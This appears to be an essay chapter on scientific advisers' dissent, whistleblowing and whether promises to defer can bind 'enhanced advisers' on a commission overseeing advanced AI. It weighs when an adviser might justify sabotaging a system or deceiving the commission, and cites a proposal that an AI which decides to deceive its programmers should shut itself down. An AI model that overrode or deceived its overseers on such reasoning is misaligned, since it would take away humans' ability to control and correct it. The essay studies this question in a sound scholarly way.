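President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. Its eighteen scientists and engineers met in Washington for two days a month. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, describe its main purpose as giving the president independent advice to weigh against the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the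 device for the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, served two terms on it.

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to fund a supersonic airliner. He told Congress that technical failure, poor economics or intolerable sonic booms could each justify changing or ending the project. According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport*, all three problems had appeared by 1969. The aircraft's design weight had grown to 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original limit, and its sonic boom had grown too. President Nixon, who had just taken office, ordered two reviews. Government officials wrote unfavourable reports on economics and noise. A panel of outside experts under Garwin went further and advised cancelling the development contracts.

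Nixon decided in September 1969 to go ahead with the project, as he was entitled to do. But his administration kept the Garwin panel's report secret and misdescribed the advice it had received. William Magruder, who ran the project, told Congress that the government's scientific advisers saw no evidence that significant environmental harm was likely. But officials reviewing the project had concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable, as von Hippel and Primack (1972) point out in *Public Interest Science*. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had opposed the project in March 1969. A year later he wrote in a letter that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical of it. Primack and von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974) treats the letter as a deliberate deception.

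Because DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He did so in 1970 as an individual, relying on public sources, and did not leak the report. He described how Boeing had repeatedly missed the contract's specifications and how the aviation agency had written easier ones each time. He also said that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The airliner would produce 125 decibels, 17 more than the limit of 108 for new jumbo jets. Every ten decibels multiplies sound power by ten, so 17 decibels is a factor of about fifty.

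Garwin compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may work for one as long as he doesn't use what another told him in confidence. After testifying, he wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited the project's supporters in Congress.

In 1970 the House of Representatives approved money for the airliner by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Both houses ended the project in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. Garwin's opposition carried authority because he had examined the government's case from inside and rejected it, but he was only one cause of the project's defeat. William Shurcliff, a physicist, had campaigned against the sonic boom in his spare time since 1967, using only public information, and Primack and von Hippel consider him perhaps the most effective of the scientists involved. Environmental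 groups also made the airliner an issue in the 1970 elections.

He was also right about the economics, to judge by the Anglo-French Concorde, which only the British and French national airlines ever bought.

Congress decided without seeing Garwin's report. Two citizens had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and in April 1971 an appeals court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Bazelon, revived their case. The government had released the report by August, as ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) records, but the project had already ended.

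Garwin dissented publicly. He took no decision away from anyone, because federal spending was for Congress to decide, and Congress had been hearing a misleading account of the advice given to the president.

### Did the testimony cost presidents their science committee?

In January 1973 Nixon abolished the committee, the post of science adviser and the office that supported them. Many people have blamed the scientists' public dissent. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Garwin (2012) says the committee's conflict with supporters of missile defence probably contributed, and that White House staff undoubtedly disliked his testimony on the airliner. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* says Garwin's public stand on both issues was probably a significant part of the reason. In *Remembering Richard Garwin*, Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025) also present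 the abolition as Nixon's response to Garwin's view of an adviser's duties.

These writers were Garwin himself and his admirers. Simmons (1975), in *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo to one of President Ford's aides, is more useful because it criticises the scientists. Simmons wrote that its role in the airliner fight proved "most damaging" to the committee, and that scientists had spoken out in a way likely to "drive a President up the wall".

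But Simmons also listed many other causes. The committee had begun as a small group of wartime colleagues who agreed with Eisenhower about defence, but had become near-strangers advising on everything from food to energy. Other White House offices had taken over much of its work. Presidents Johnson and Nixon both associated it with scientists who opposed the Vietnam War, and Nixon's staff thought its main idea was to spend more money on existing projects. Guy Stever, who took over the science adviser's duties in 1973, gives a similar list in *In War and Peace* (2002). He accepts that public dissent was an immediate reason but calls it simplistic to blame the fight over missile defence alone.

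Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* reports that a scientist who supported Nixon gave reporters the official explanation, which was that the science office had been so successful that government agencies no longer needed it. The Federation of American Scientists thought instead that the committee had suffered for giving its honest opinion.

Advisers could anger officials with candid advice even when they gave it only in secret. Each year a panel that included Garwin sent the president a top-secret assessment of how an enemy could defeat the army's latest missile defence. On a memo about this work, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote, "We must get PSAC out of strategy", referring to the President's Science Advisory Committee.

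The testimony probably contributed to the committee's abolition, but the committee was already weak and lasted nearly three years after Garwin's first appearance. Nixon abolished it after winning re-election, in a reorganisation that also removed two other White House bodies. Congress and President Ford restored a White House science office in 1976.

Committee members had tried to avoid a breach. Garwin recalls that before testifying on missile defence, some of them asked DuBridge whether they should resign first. He consulted Nixon and told them to stay, because Congress ought to hear their personal views. If their testimony nevertheless helped to end the committee, part of the cost of breach in the threshold formula can arise even when an adviser has broken no rule, and in this case it also fell on colleagues who had said nothing.

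### The advisor's dilemma

Officials want scientists for their reputations as well as their advice. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a light missile defence against China and cited seven eminent scientists who opposed a heavier system against the Soviet Union. *Advice and Dissent* points out that he did not mention that six of the seven also opposed the light system. Later the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, cited a secret committee report as support for missile defence until two committee members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, publicly contradicted him.

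In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel describe the choice an adviser faces when the government misleads the public. Staying helps the government do so, but resigning deprives it of good advice. The adviser could also speak out without resigning, but officials expect loyalty and would probably stop consulting anyone who did, and a yes-man might then fill the position.

Advisers who keep quiet sometimes compare themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality. Primack and von Hippel reply that this comparison treats Congress and the public as the president's opponents in a case where the president has hired nearly all the lawyers. They think an adviser on national policy is more like a public health officer, whose first duty is to the public. Other advisers say the people elected the president to decide, and an adviser only has to keep the president well informed. Primack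 and von Hippel call this a theory of elected dictatorship, since voters and Congress cannot hold a president to account for ignoring warnings they never heard. To advisers who say a lone scientist cannot win, they cite Shurcliff as a counterexample, but they admit that an insider who makes one public statement and then goes back to work will usually just annoy officials.

Estlund and Feaver give good reasons for experts to obey elected leaders who know less than they do. These reasons support leaving the decision with the president, but they do not require advisers to hide the arguments from everyone else.

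A better defence of confidentiality is that leaders who expect to read their advisers' objections in the newspaper will consult fewer people and choose more docile ones. Nixon's treatment of his committee fits this prediction. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* reports on a later meeting of past and present science advisers who faced the same problem. Their advice had to be confidential to be useful, but their authority depended on public trust in their expertise. They could not agree on a better system.

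Primack and von Hippel think that advisers who stay silent to keep their influence for later usually overestimate what it will be worth. People in a political fight soon learn how hard it is to achieve anything, and may lower their estimate of success tenfold. An adviser may then compare a 5% chance of winning by going public now with a 50% chance of winning some future argument from inside. But the 50% estimate doesn't yet account for opposition, and the same correction would reduce it to 5%. One scientist who had helped to write a secret 1966 report against bombing North Vietnam saw the bombing continue and the military twist a related proposal. He said, "I was a dupe," and resigned from all his advisory posts.

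Primack and von Hippel propose two guidelines. Advisers should tell the public about government policies they believe may threaten public health and welfare, and should speak out when they believe officials are needlessly damaging public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. Primack and von Hippel do not condemn leaking information the public is entitled to, but they say a named expert who explains a suppressed report usually has more effect than the leaked report alone.

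Both guidelines depend on what the adviser believes, and neither specifies how confident the adviser must be. Under the unilateralist's curse, almost any policy is likely to seem dangerous to at least one of thirty advisers. This matters less for speech than for sabotage, because other experts can answer a public argument before anyone acts on it. Von Hippel and Primack rely on this kind of correction, but they would have less reason to if only a few equally enhanced colleagues could find an enhanced adviser's mistake.

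### Have advisers raised false alarms?

In 1974 Primack and von Hippel wrote that they knew of many advisers who had failed to warn the public, but not of "a single case" in which an adviser had sought publicity for an unfounded concern. If this were generally true, deciders would have little to fear from open dissent.

Their evidence was thin, because their writings describe only about five occasions on which advisers publicly challenged the government. Even if 45% of such warnings were unfounded, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all five were sound. They also chose the cases themselves and mostly agreed with the dissenters.

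One of the five shows how hard it is to call a warning unfounded. In 1968 a panel under the chemist Kenneth Pitzer concluded that underground nuclear tests in Alaska's Aleutian Islands might trigger earthquakes and tidal waves. The government suppressed the panel's report, but Pitzer got permission to state his own views publicly. In 1971 the United States exploded a bomb of about five megatons there, and no disaster followed. That does not prove Pitzer wrong, because a disaster with a one-in-ten chance usually doesn't happen. But his warning can't be counted as a success either, since no outcome could have refuted it.

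A better counterexample is the Gaither committee, another panel of outside advisers, which secretly warned Eisenhower in 1957 that the Soviet Union might soon gain a dangerous lead in long-range missiles. Some members wanted the public to hear this, and someone leaked the substance of the report to the Washington Post. Politicians used the supposed missile gap to win votes and argue for a larger arsenal, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles.

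The artificial sweetener cyclamate is a more awkward case for Primack and von Hippel, who criticise a board of advisers for quietly tolerating official inaction on it for almost fifteen years. In October 1969 Jacqueline Verrett, a government scientist, went public by showing television viewers deformed chick embryos from eggs she had injected with cyclamate. The government restricted it within weeks, after other researchers had found tumours in rats. Later reviews, including one for the National Academy of Sciences in 1985, found that cyclamate by itself probably does not cause cancer, and many countries allow it. Nobody could have known this in 1974, but the alarm that Primack and von Hippel wanted sooner now looks largely mistaken.

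They also conceded in 1972 that a few outside scientists had been irresponsible in public debates, and warned that people might act hastily on a false alarm. Silence may still be the more common mistake. But an enhanced adviser cannot conclude that their own alarm is sound because few false alarms are known.

### Ellsberg's leak and Nutt's lecture

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had worked on a secret 7,000-page Defense Department history of the decisions that led America into Vietnam. It showed that several administrations had misled the public, and in October 1969 he began to copy it. He first took it to Senator William Fulbright and other opponents of the war in Congress. After they did not release it, he gave it to The New York Times, which began publishing it in June 1971. He held back the volumes on peace negotiations to avoid disrupting the talks.

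Ellsberg gave himself up and admitted what he had done. He faced up to 115 years in prison, but in 1973 a judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct, including a White House team's burglary of his psychiatrist's office. The war continued. Ellsberg later wished that he had released documents several years earlier, before the United States sent most of its troops.

His leak broke secrecy rules on a large scale, but he acted more openly than Hall or Fuchs and gave the information to the American public rather than a foreign government. Readers could also check his evidence by comparing the documents with what presidents had said. But he said, in a remark that Primack and von Hippel quote, that his former colleagues looked at him with the awe due to an astronaut who had cut his own cord and floated off into space.

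David Nutt, a psychiatrist, was the unpaid chair of Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In 2008 the government decided to move cannabis into a more serious legal category against the council's advice. Nutt revealed no secrets, but in a 2009 lecture he criticised the decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. When a version of the lecture was published that October, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying that he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

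Johnson had a point, since a chair who publicly attacks a settled policy makes it harder for ministers to treat the council as neutral. But Nutt was presenting research in his own field, and the only harm to the government was that it had lost an argument. Dismissing him did it more harm. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks, and Nutt set up an independent committee that continued to publish the same conclusions. Neither side gained much, since cannabis stayed in the stricter category.

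### Breaking rules in an emergency

On 3 January 2020, Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample from a patient with a mysterious pneumonia. The same day, China's health ministry told laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission. By 5 January Zhang's team had sequenced the genome of a new coronavirus, and they reported it to the authorities and advised precautions in public places. The authorities had still not published a genome by 11 January. That day Edward Holmes, an Australian colleague, called Zhang and asked to release his team's genome. Zhang agreed, and Holmes put it online. The next day officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", and China shared other genomes internationally.

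Scientists immediately used the sequence to design tests and vaccines. Zhang saved a day if the authorities would have published on 12 January anyway, and possibly much more if his release forced them to act. He took little risk with other people's safety, because the virus was already spreading and its genome sequence was far more useful for fighting it than for causing harm.

Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor in Seattle, was running a flu study that had collected thousands of nasal swabs. She wanted to test them for the coronavirus, but federal and state officials refused because her laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and the volunteers had not agreed to this use of their samples. On 25 February 2020 her team began testing anyway. They soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled, which meant it was spreading locally. They told health officials, and the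 state laboratory confirmed the result. Regulators then ordered the team to stop, although the finding had changed how officials understood the outbreak.

The rules Chu broke guard against unreliable laboratories, which could frighten healthy people or reassure infected ones. But others could repeat her test within a day, so any mistake would have been small and brief. Other laboratories could likewise compare Zhang's sequence with their own. Both had tried official routes and acted openly, and under the threshold formula both had a lot to gain and little to lose. Few decisions about advanced AI are as easy to check or reverse.

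### The 2025 dissent letter

On 30 June 2025 several hundred employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency published a "declaration of dissent" addressed to its head, Lee Zeldin. They accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific evidence to benefit polluters. Some signed anonymously.

The EPA put close to 150 signers of the dissent letter on leave and investigated them, then fired some and told many others that they faced suspension (Bogardus 2026, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*). Seven former employees sued for reinstatement in July 2026. They say that they signed on their own time, and that the agency picked them because they had fewer job protections, not because they had done anything wrong (Wagner 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). Their union sued separately in September, arguing that the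 agency ended its union contract partly to make the signers easier to discipline (Wagner 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

The seven are relying on a line of Supreme Court decisions that began in 1968. These decisions give public employees some protection when they speak as citizens on matters of public concern, but courts weigh it against the employer's need to run an efficient service. In 2006 the Court decided that this protection does not cover what employees say as part of their jobs. The Constitution therefore protects a signed public letter better than a frank memo to a superior, although an institution that wants to hear about problems early should prefer the memo.

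Federal employees can also appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order an agency to give them their jobs back. But from 2017 to 2022, the board had too few members to decide appeals. At the end of June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may freely fire members of independent agencies, and a day later it refused to hear the case of a board member the president had fired, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. A president can now fire board members for ruling that the administration wrongly punished a dissenter.

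### Procedures for official dissent

The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971. The year before, about 50 diplomats had signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and Nixon had wanted to fire them. Any diplomat can use the channel to send a policy objection to the secretary of state's planning staff, who must normally give a substantive reply within 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation. Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of these messages a year.

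In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, used the State Department's Dissent Channel to send a protest by 20 colleagues against their government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon and Kissinger kept supporting Pakistan and removed Blood from his post. Later dissenters had more protection but not much more influence. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged President Obama to order strikes on the Syrian government, and he did not. In 2017 about a thousand people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they could "get with the program" or go.

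A message from Kabul in July 2021 came closer to working. Twenty-three embassy staff warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and asked for a faster evacuation. The secretary of state read it and replied, and the department was already speeding up some flights, but Kabul fell a month later with many people still waiting. Congress then demanded the text. The department resisted for months, arguing that diplomats would stop writing honestly if they expected politicians to read their messages. It then let some members see the message with the names removed, which protected the writers.

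The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, has a procedure better suited to technical disputes. An employee can submit a written "differing professional opinion." It goes for review to a panel of experts who did not work on the disputed decision, and the employee can nominate candidates for one seat. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the commissioners or the head of the staff. The agency can publish the record if the employee wishes.

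Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued from 1991 that the agency was underestimating the danger from cracked tubes in steam generators. Ten years later, an independent committee found that several of his concerns had merit. In 2013 Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that it could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his opinion and his appeal. The plant has run safely since, but a few years of safe operation are little evidence of how it would withstand a rare earthquake. In an internal study published in 2018, some employees who had used the agency's dissent procedures said that managers had punished them for it, for instance by lowering their performance ratings.

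These cases may make such procedures look worse than they are, since an objection that a manager quietly accepts doesn't make the news. But a ten-year review is too slow for a commission about to approve an AI system. The commission would need to delay approval during the review and set a deadline for the review to finish. Letting the dissenter nominate a reviewer would also help where few people can follow the argument.

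After Nutt's dismissal, the British government adopted new principles for scientific advice in March 2010. Advisers may publish their research and discuss their advice even when it conflicts with policy, as long as they respect confidentiality and say in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected advice, and on important matters they should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. Advisers must respect the government's right to decide. Both sides must avoid undermining "mutual trust", a term vague enough that a minister could use it to justify another dismissal like Nutt's.

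Ministers have since overruled the drugs council several times without dismissing its chair. For example, they banned the stimulant khat in 2014 and possession of nitrous oxide for recreational use in 2023. But they can also keep critics off the council. In 2019 officials blocked a candidate who had criticised government policy on social media, and the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the council in protest. A commission could likewise hire only enhanced advisers who have never disagreed with it.

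### Protection for AI company staff

Employees of AI companies now come closest to the advisers in the hypothetical commission, because they know about dangers that outsiders cannot easily see. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for a "right to warn" the public, partly because secrecy agreements had discouraged some of them from speaking. They proposed letting staff report concerns anonymously to the company's board, regulators and independent experts, and go public if no such process existed.

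California gave them part of this in a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at developers of the most advanced AI models. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and managers able to deal with the problem, but not to newspapers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the country, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026.

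European protection is broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. Staff can report inside the company or to a public authority, and they may go public if the authority fails to act in time or if they reasonably expect imminent or irreversible harm. But the rules cover only reports of legal breaches, so they don't protect staff who warn about a dangerous system that breaks no law.

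All these laws depend on whether the employee's belief was reasonable. For federal whistleblowers, American courts ask whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably hold the same belief. An enhanced adviser who reported that a company had hidden a failed test would easily meet this standard. One who said only that the alignment scheme would fail would need other experts to vouch for the reasons, and perhaps only other enhanced advisers could do so.

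## Whether a promise to accept the deciders' verdict can bind

An adviser with good channels for dissent can still lose the argument, and the commission needs to know what the adviser will do then. It could ask every enhanced adviser to promise, before seeing any confidential material, to abide by its verdicts. Most would have good reason to agree, since the commission will share secrets only with people it trusts. But the promise matters most when an adviser is sure that a verdict will cause a disaster, and breaking the promise will then look better than keeping it. An adviser who foresees this may be unable to make the promise sincerely.

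### Promises between strict utilitarians

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that strict utilitarians, who always do whatever will have the best results, cannot give one another useful promises. Suppose an adviser and a commissioner are both strict utilitarians, reason perfectly, and know this about each other. The adviser promises to defer, but the commissioner already knew that the adviser would defer only if deferring was best. The promise could change what is best if the commissioner relied on it, because letting down someone who relies on you does harm. But the commissioner has no reason to rely on it unless the adviser already has a reason to keep it, and the adviser has no such reason unless the commissioner relies on it, so the promise gives neither of them a new reason to act.

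The philosophers Peter Singer and David Lewis replied in 1972 that trust can sustain itself once it exists. Suppose breaking the promise would do 3 units of good, but would do 10 units of harm by disappointing a commissioner who was certain the adviser would keep it. If the commissioner is 90% confident, the expected harm is 9, so the adviser keeps the promise, as the commissioner expected. If the commissioner is only 10% confident, the expected harm is 1, so the adviser breaks it, again as the commissioner expected. People who grew up seeing promises kept start with high confidence. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* argues that this kind of answer is inadequate and that nobody can consistently describe an ideal society of open strict utilitarians.

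Even if Singer and Lewis are right, their reply works only for everyday promises. When the adviser thinks that breaking its promise will do 1,000 units of good, no amount of trust makes keeping it better than breaking it, and a commissioner who understands this will not trust the promise. The threshold formula had the same weakness, since a fixed weight against breaking a promise mattered least when the stakes were highest.

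### The toxin puzzle

The difficulty extends beyond utilitarians. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect the intention, and the money will arrive hours before the time for drinking and can be kept without drinking. But a person who plans to take the money and not drink the toxin does not intend to drink it, and the contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring a hitman to punish a change of mind.

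Kavka concludes that people cannot intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them, just as they cannot believe something just because the belief would benefit them. Intentions depend on reasons for the act itself, and when tomorrow afternoon comes there will be no reason to drink the toxin. The adviser's promise has the same structure. The commission rewards a sincere intention to defer with access and influence, and the adviser already has both by the time deferring becomes painful. A commission may attach penalties that Kavka's billionaire rules out, but the threat of prison will do little to deter an adviser who expects everyone to die.

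The philosopher David Gauthier thinks it is rational to drink the toxin. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain from harvesting together, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the help. If both know this, they harvest alone and both do worse. Gauthier proposes judging whole courses of action instead of single acts. A person should honour an assurance if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never given it. The farmer who gets help and returns it passes this test, as does the person who drinks the toxin and is ill for a day but becomes a millionaire. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting an important interview, may break the promise, because keeping it would leave them worse off than if they had never made it.

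Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in his theory of "resolute choice". A resolute person adopts the best plan available and carries it out, even if a fresh calculation halfway through would favour dropping it. People who always recalculate can only adopt plans that they will still like at every later stage, so they lose the benefits of all the others. Mele (1996) criticises both replies in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. The obvious objection is that the money is already in the bank, so the drinker seems to gain nothing by being ill.

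Gauthier's test would, unexpectedly, release from their promise the advisers who had contributed most. Under the test, an adviser has to compare keeping the promise with never having made it. Without the promise, the commission would not have hired the adviser, who would then have had no way to plant a fault in the system. If the commission would have approved the same system anyway, keeping the promise leaves the world no worse off than refusing the job would have, and the adviser should keep it. But if the adviser's own research made the system possible, keeping the promise may leave the world much worse off, in which case it lapses.

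Gauthier's theory is about people whose aims conflict. He sets aside the aim that the world should go as well as possible, because fully informed people who shared it would agree. Advisers and commissioners may share that aim and still disagree because neither group is fully informed, a case Gauthier did not have in mind.

His treatment of risk fits the commission more closely. In a variation on the harvest, the farmer has an 80% chance of getting 8 from exchanging help and otherwise gets nothing, while working alone gets him 5. Exchanging help has an expected value of 6.4, so promising looks sensible. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than never having made it, so he would break it. The only promise he can honestly make is to return the help if he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if his help is returned, 0 if it isn't, and 9 from working alone. An 80% chance of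 10 is worth 8, which is less than 9, so the neighbour refuses. A commission would have the same reason to turn down an adviser who promised to defer unless deferring proved disastrous.

Gauthier answers that people can adopt general policies. Someone who keeps every promise of a certain kind can keep one that turns out badly, because the policy as a whole has left them better off. But he says nobody can sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person carrying it out, because that loss would exceed everything the policy had gained. By the same reasoning, an adviser could sincerely promise to accept a hundred harmful mistakes but not the end of humanity, unless that disaster would have happened even without the adviser's work.

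### Reasons that a promise rules out

These arguments all weigh keeping the promise against breaking it. Raz thinks a promise changes which reasons people may weigh. Molina (2019), in *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?*, explains that on this view a promise to water someone's plants gives the promiser a reason to water them and a second reason, which Raz calls an exclusionary reason, not to act on some of the considerations against it. Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, says that people who take a promise seriously don't consider the appeal of a rival entertainment when deciding what to do.

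A promise that rules out "I think the commission is wrong" as a reason for action might restrain an adviser when a heavy penalty would not, because it excludes that reason however much is at stake. The adviser can still believe the commission is wrong and say so. Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), argues that people should have the power to bind themselves in this way because it gives them more control over their lives and makes possible forms of cooperation that depend on trust. For example, an adviser who could not give up the option of acting alone would never get to see the secret test results.

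Raz does not think a promise can exclude every consideration. In his example, Colin promises his wife to make all decisions about their son's education solely in the boy's interests. This excludes Colin's convenience, but it could not entitle him to ignore the rights of somebody he robbed to pay the school fees. The deaths of millions of people who promised nothing look like another consideration that no promise can exclude. The commission's best reply is that it has considered the danger and judged it unlikely, and that the adviser has promised only not to act on a different estimate, which does not require disregarding deaths. That is more plausible, but it works only if the commission really has considered the danger.

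Some critics of Raz say exclusionary reasons are only ordinary reasons with great weight. If so, a large enough disaster outweighs them, and the adviser must again use the threshold formula. Other theories of promising also leave room for exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep promises on the assurance people deliberately give one another, but the duty doesn't hold when there is "special justification" for breaking the promise. John Rawls thought promises bind only when the practice of promising is fair.

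### Yudkowsky's rules for an untrustworthy mind

Yudkowsky defends firm rules on different grounds. He argues that an adviser's belief that a case is exceptional is poor evidence, because human brains evolved to find good reasons for taking power. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* compares this to running on corrupted hardware, and proposes the rule "do not cheat to seize power even when it would provide a net benefit". The rule includes cases where the benefit is real because everyone thinks theirs is such a case, so a rule against seizing power when it only *seems* beneficial would restrain nobody. The justification is still consequentialist, because people who follow the rule do better than people who trust their own exceptions.

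Yudkowsky calls a rule of this sort an ethical injunction. He argues that people who know about their biases cannot rely on correcting for them and then calculating, because the same biased mind makes the correction. He adds that people who claim to have outgrown a moral rule nearly always want a more lenient one. Certain acts also tend to go badly wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. People should therefore decide whether they are wiser than the rule before they are tempted to break it.

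A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that overriding the commission is justified in one case in a thousand, and that an adviser recognises such a case 95% of the time. If bias also convinces the adviser that overriding is justified in 2% of the other cases, fewer than one in twenty of the adviser's convictions is correct. If enhancement made false convictions ten times rarer, about 32% would be correct. Most would still be wrong, but under the threshold formula 32% can be enough to justify sabotage if a mistake would cause only a short delay. The case for an absolute rule therefore weakens as advisers' judgment improves.

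Yudkowsky accepts this for some minds, and would not apply the rule to a society of AI systems that made well-calibrated estimates and had no built-in tendency to be corrupted by power. An enhanced adviser might claim the same exemption, but there is little reason to think that enhancement would meet either of its two conditions. Whether enhancement improves calibration is an open question. Yudkowsky attributes the tendency to be corrupted by power to specific circuits in the brain, and nothing suggests that raising general intelligence would remove them. The commission also could not tell an adviser who had outgrown the rule from one who only felt that way, and the adviser might not be able to either.

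Yudkowsky does not claim that such rules hold in every possible case. In February 1944 Knut Haukelid, a Norwegian saboteur, sank a ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme and killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky says he cannot condemn the sinking, though Germany would probably not have got the bomb anyway. But Haukelid is a poor model for a lone adviser, because his superiors in London had considered the likely deaths and told him to go ahead.

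Yudkowsky proposes that an AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers should shut itself down without reconsidering, because a fault is much more likely than a sound reason. A human adviser could similarly promise to hand back all access and explain why if they become convinced that the commission has to be deceived. This is much easier to promise sincerely than staying silent, because the adviser can still warn others. Yudkowsky adds that an adviser who kept deceit in reserve for emergencies would also lose the trust that an honest warning needs.

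### Promises made before enhancement

A person could promise to accept the deciders' verdict before being enhanced, while their judgment is still ordinary. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a reason to doubt that the promise would still bind them afterwards. On the view Parfit favours, being the same person over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. After a great change, it may be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. The weaker the connections between them, the more plausible it is that the earlier self's promise no longer binds the later one. People can easily promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves, but it is less clear that they can commit their own later selves.

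Parfit describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as somebody else. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that only the young man she married could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

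The Russian gave the decision to his wife, who would not change as he did, instead of relying on his later self's conscience. She needs no counter-argument, because she promised to refuse however good his reasons were. Someone about to become an enhanced adviser could likewise give an unenhanced trustee the power to cut off their access to the system, with instructions to ignore later pleas. A trustee who felt obliged to win the debate with a much more intelligent person would be a weak safeguard.

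The comparison is also weaker because the Russian feared that he would get worse, whereas enhancement is meant to help the adviser understand more. If the adviser's aims have changed, the trustee should hold firm, as the wife did. If only the adviser's factual beliefs have changed, the earlier self may well have wanted the new beliefs to count. The promise still lets them count as advice. However, a trustee may find it hard to tell whether the adviser's aims have changed or only the beliefs. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the example is more complicated than Parfit allowed, and that people might find it far harder to live in a world that treated one person as a series of selves.

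Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to proceed slowly. A person whose intelligence rose in small steps could renew the promise at each step, so the commission would always have a recent promise from them. But the genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen favours act on embryos. Someone enhanced before birth has no unenhanced earlier self who could make the promise, and nobody would hold an adult to a promise their parents had made.

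### What promises and oaths do in experiments

Ordinary people often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had pairs of strangers play a game for money. The first player could take $5 for each of them or leave the decision to the second. The second could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. A first player who got nothing could not tell whether the second had refused to roll or had rolled badly. Without messages, 56% of first players left the decision to the second, and 44% of second players chose to roll. In another version, the second player could send a message beforehand, often a promise to roll, and the figures rose to 74% and 67%.

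Unenforceable words therefore changed behaviour even when a breach was hard to detect. A third of the second players still took the money, for a gain of only $4. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. Christoph Vanberg tested this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) by switching some of the partners after the messages were sent. People were more likely to cooperate with a partner to whom they had made a promise than with one who had received the same promise from somebody else. A commission should therefore have each adviser promise personally, and not rely on an assurance from their institution.

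Oaths have weaker effects, which depend on their wording. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who reported their income in a tax game played for real money. Ten significantly raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Experts could not reliably predict which oaths would work best, so a commission should test the wording of its oath.

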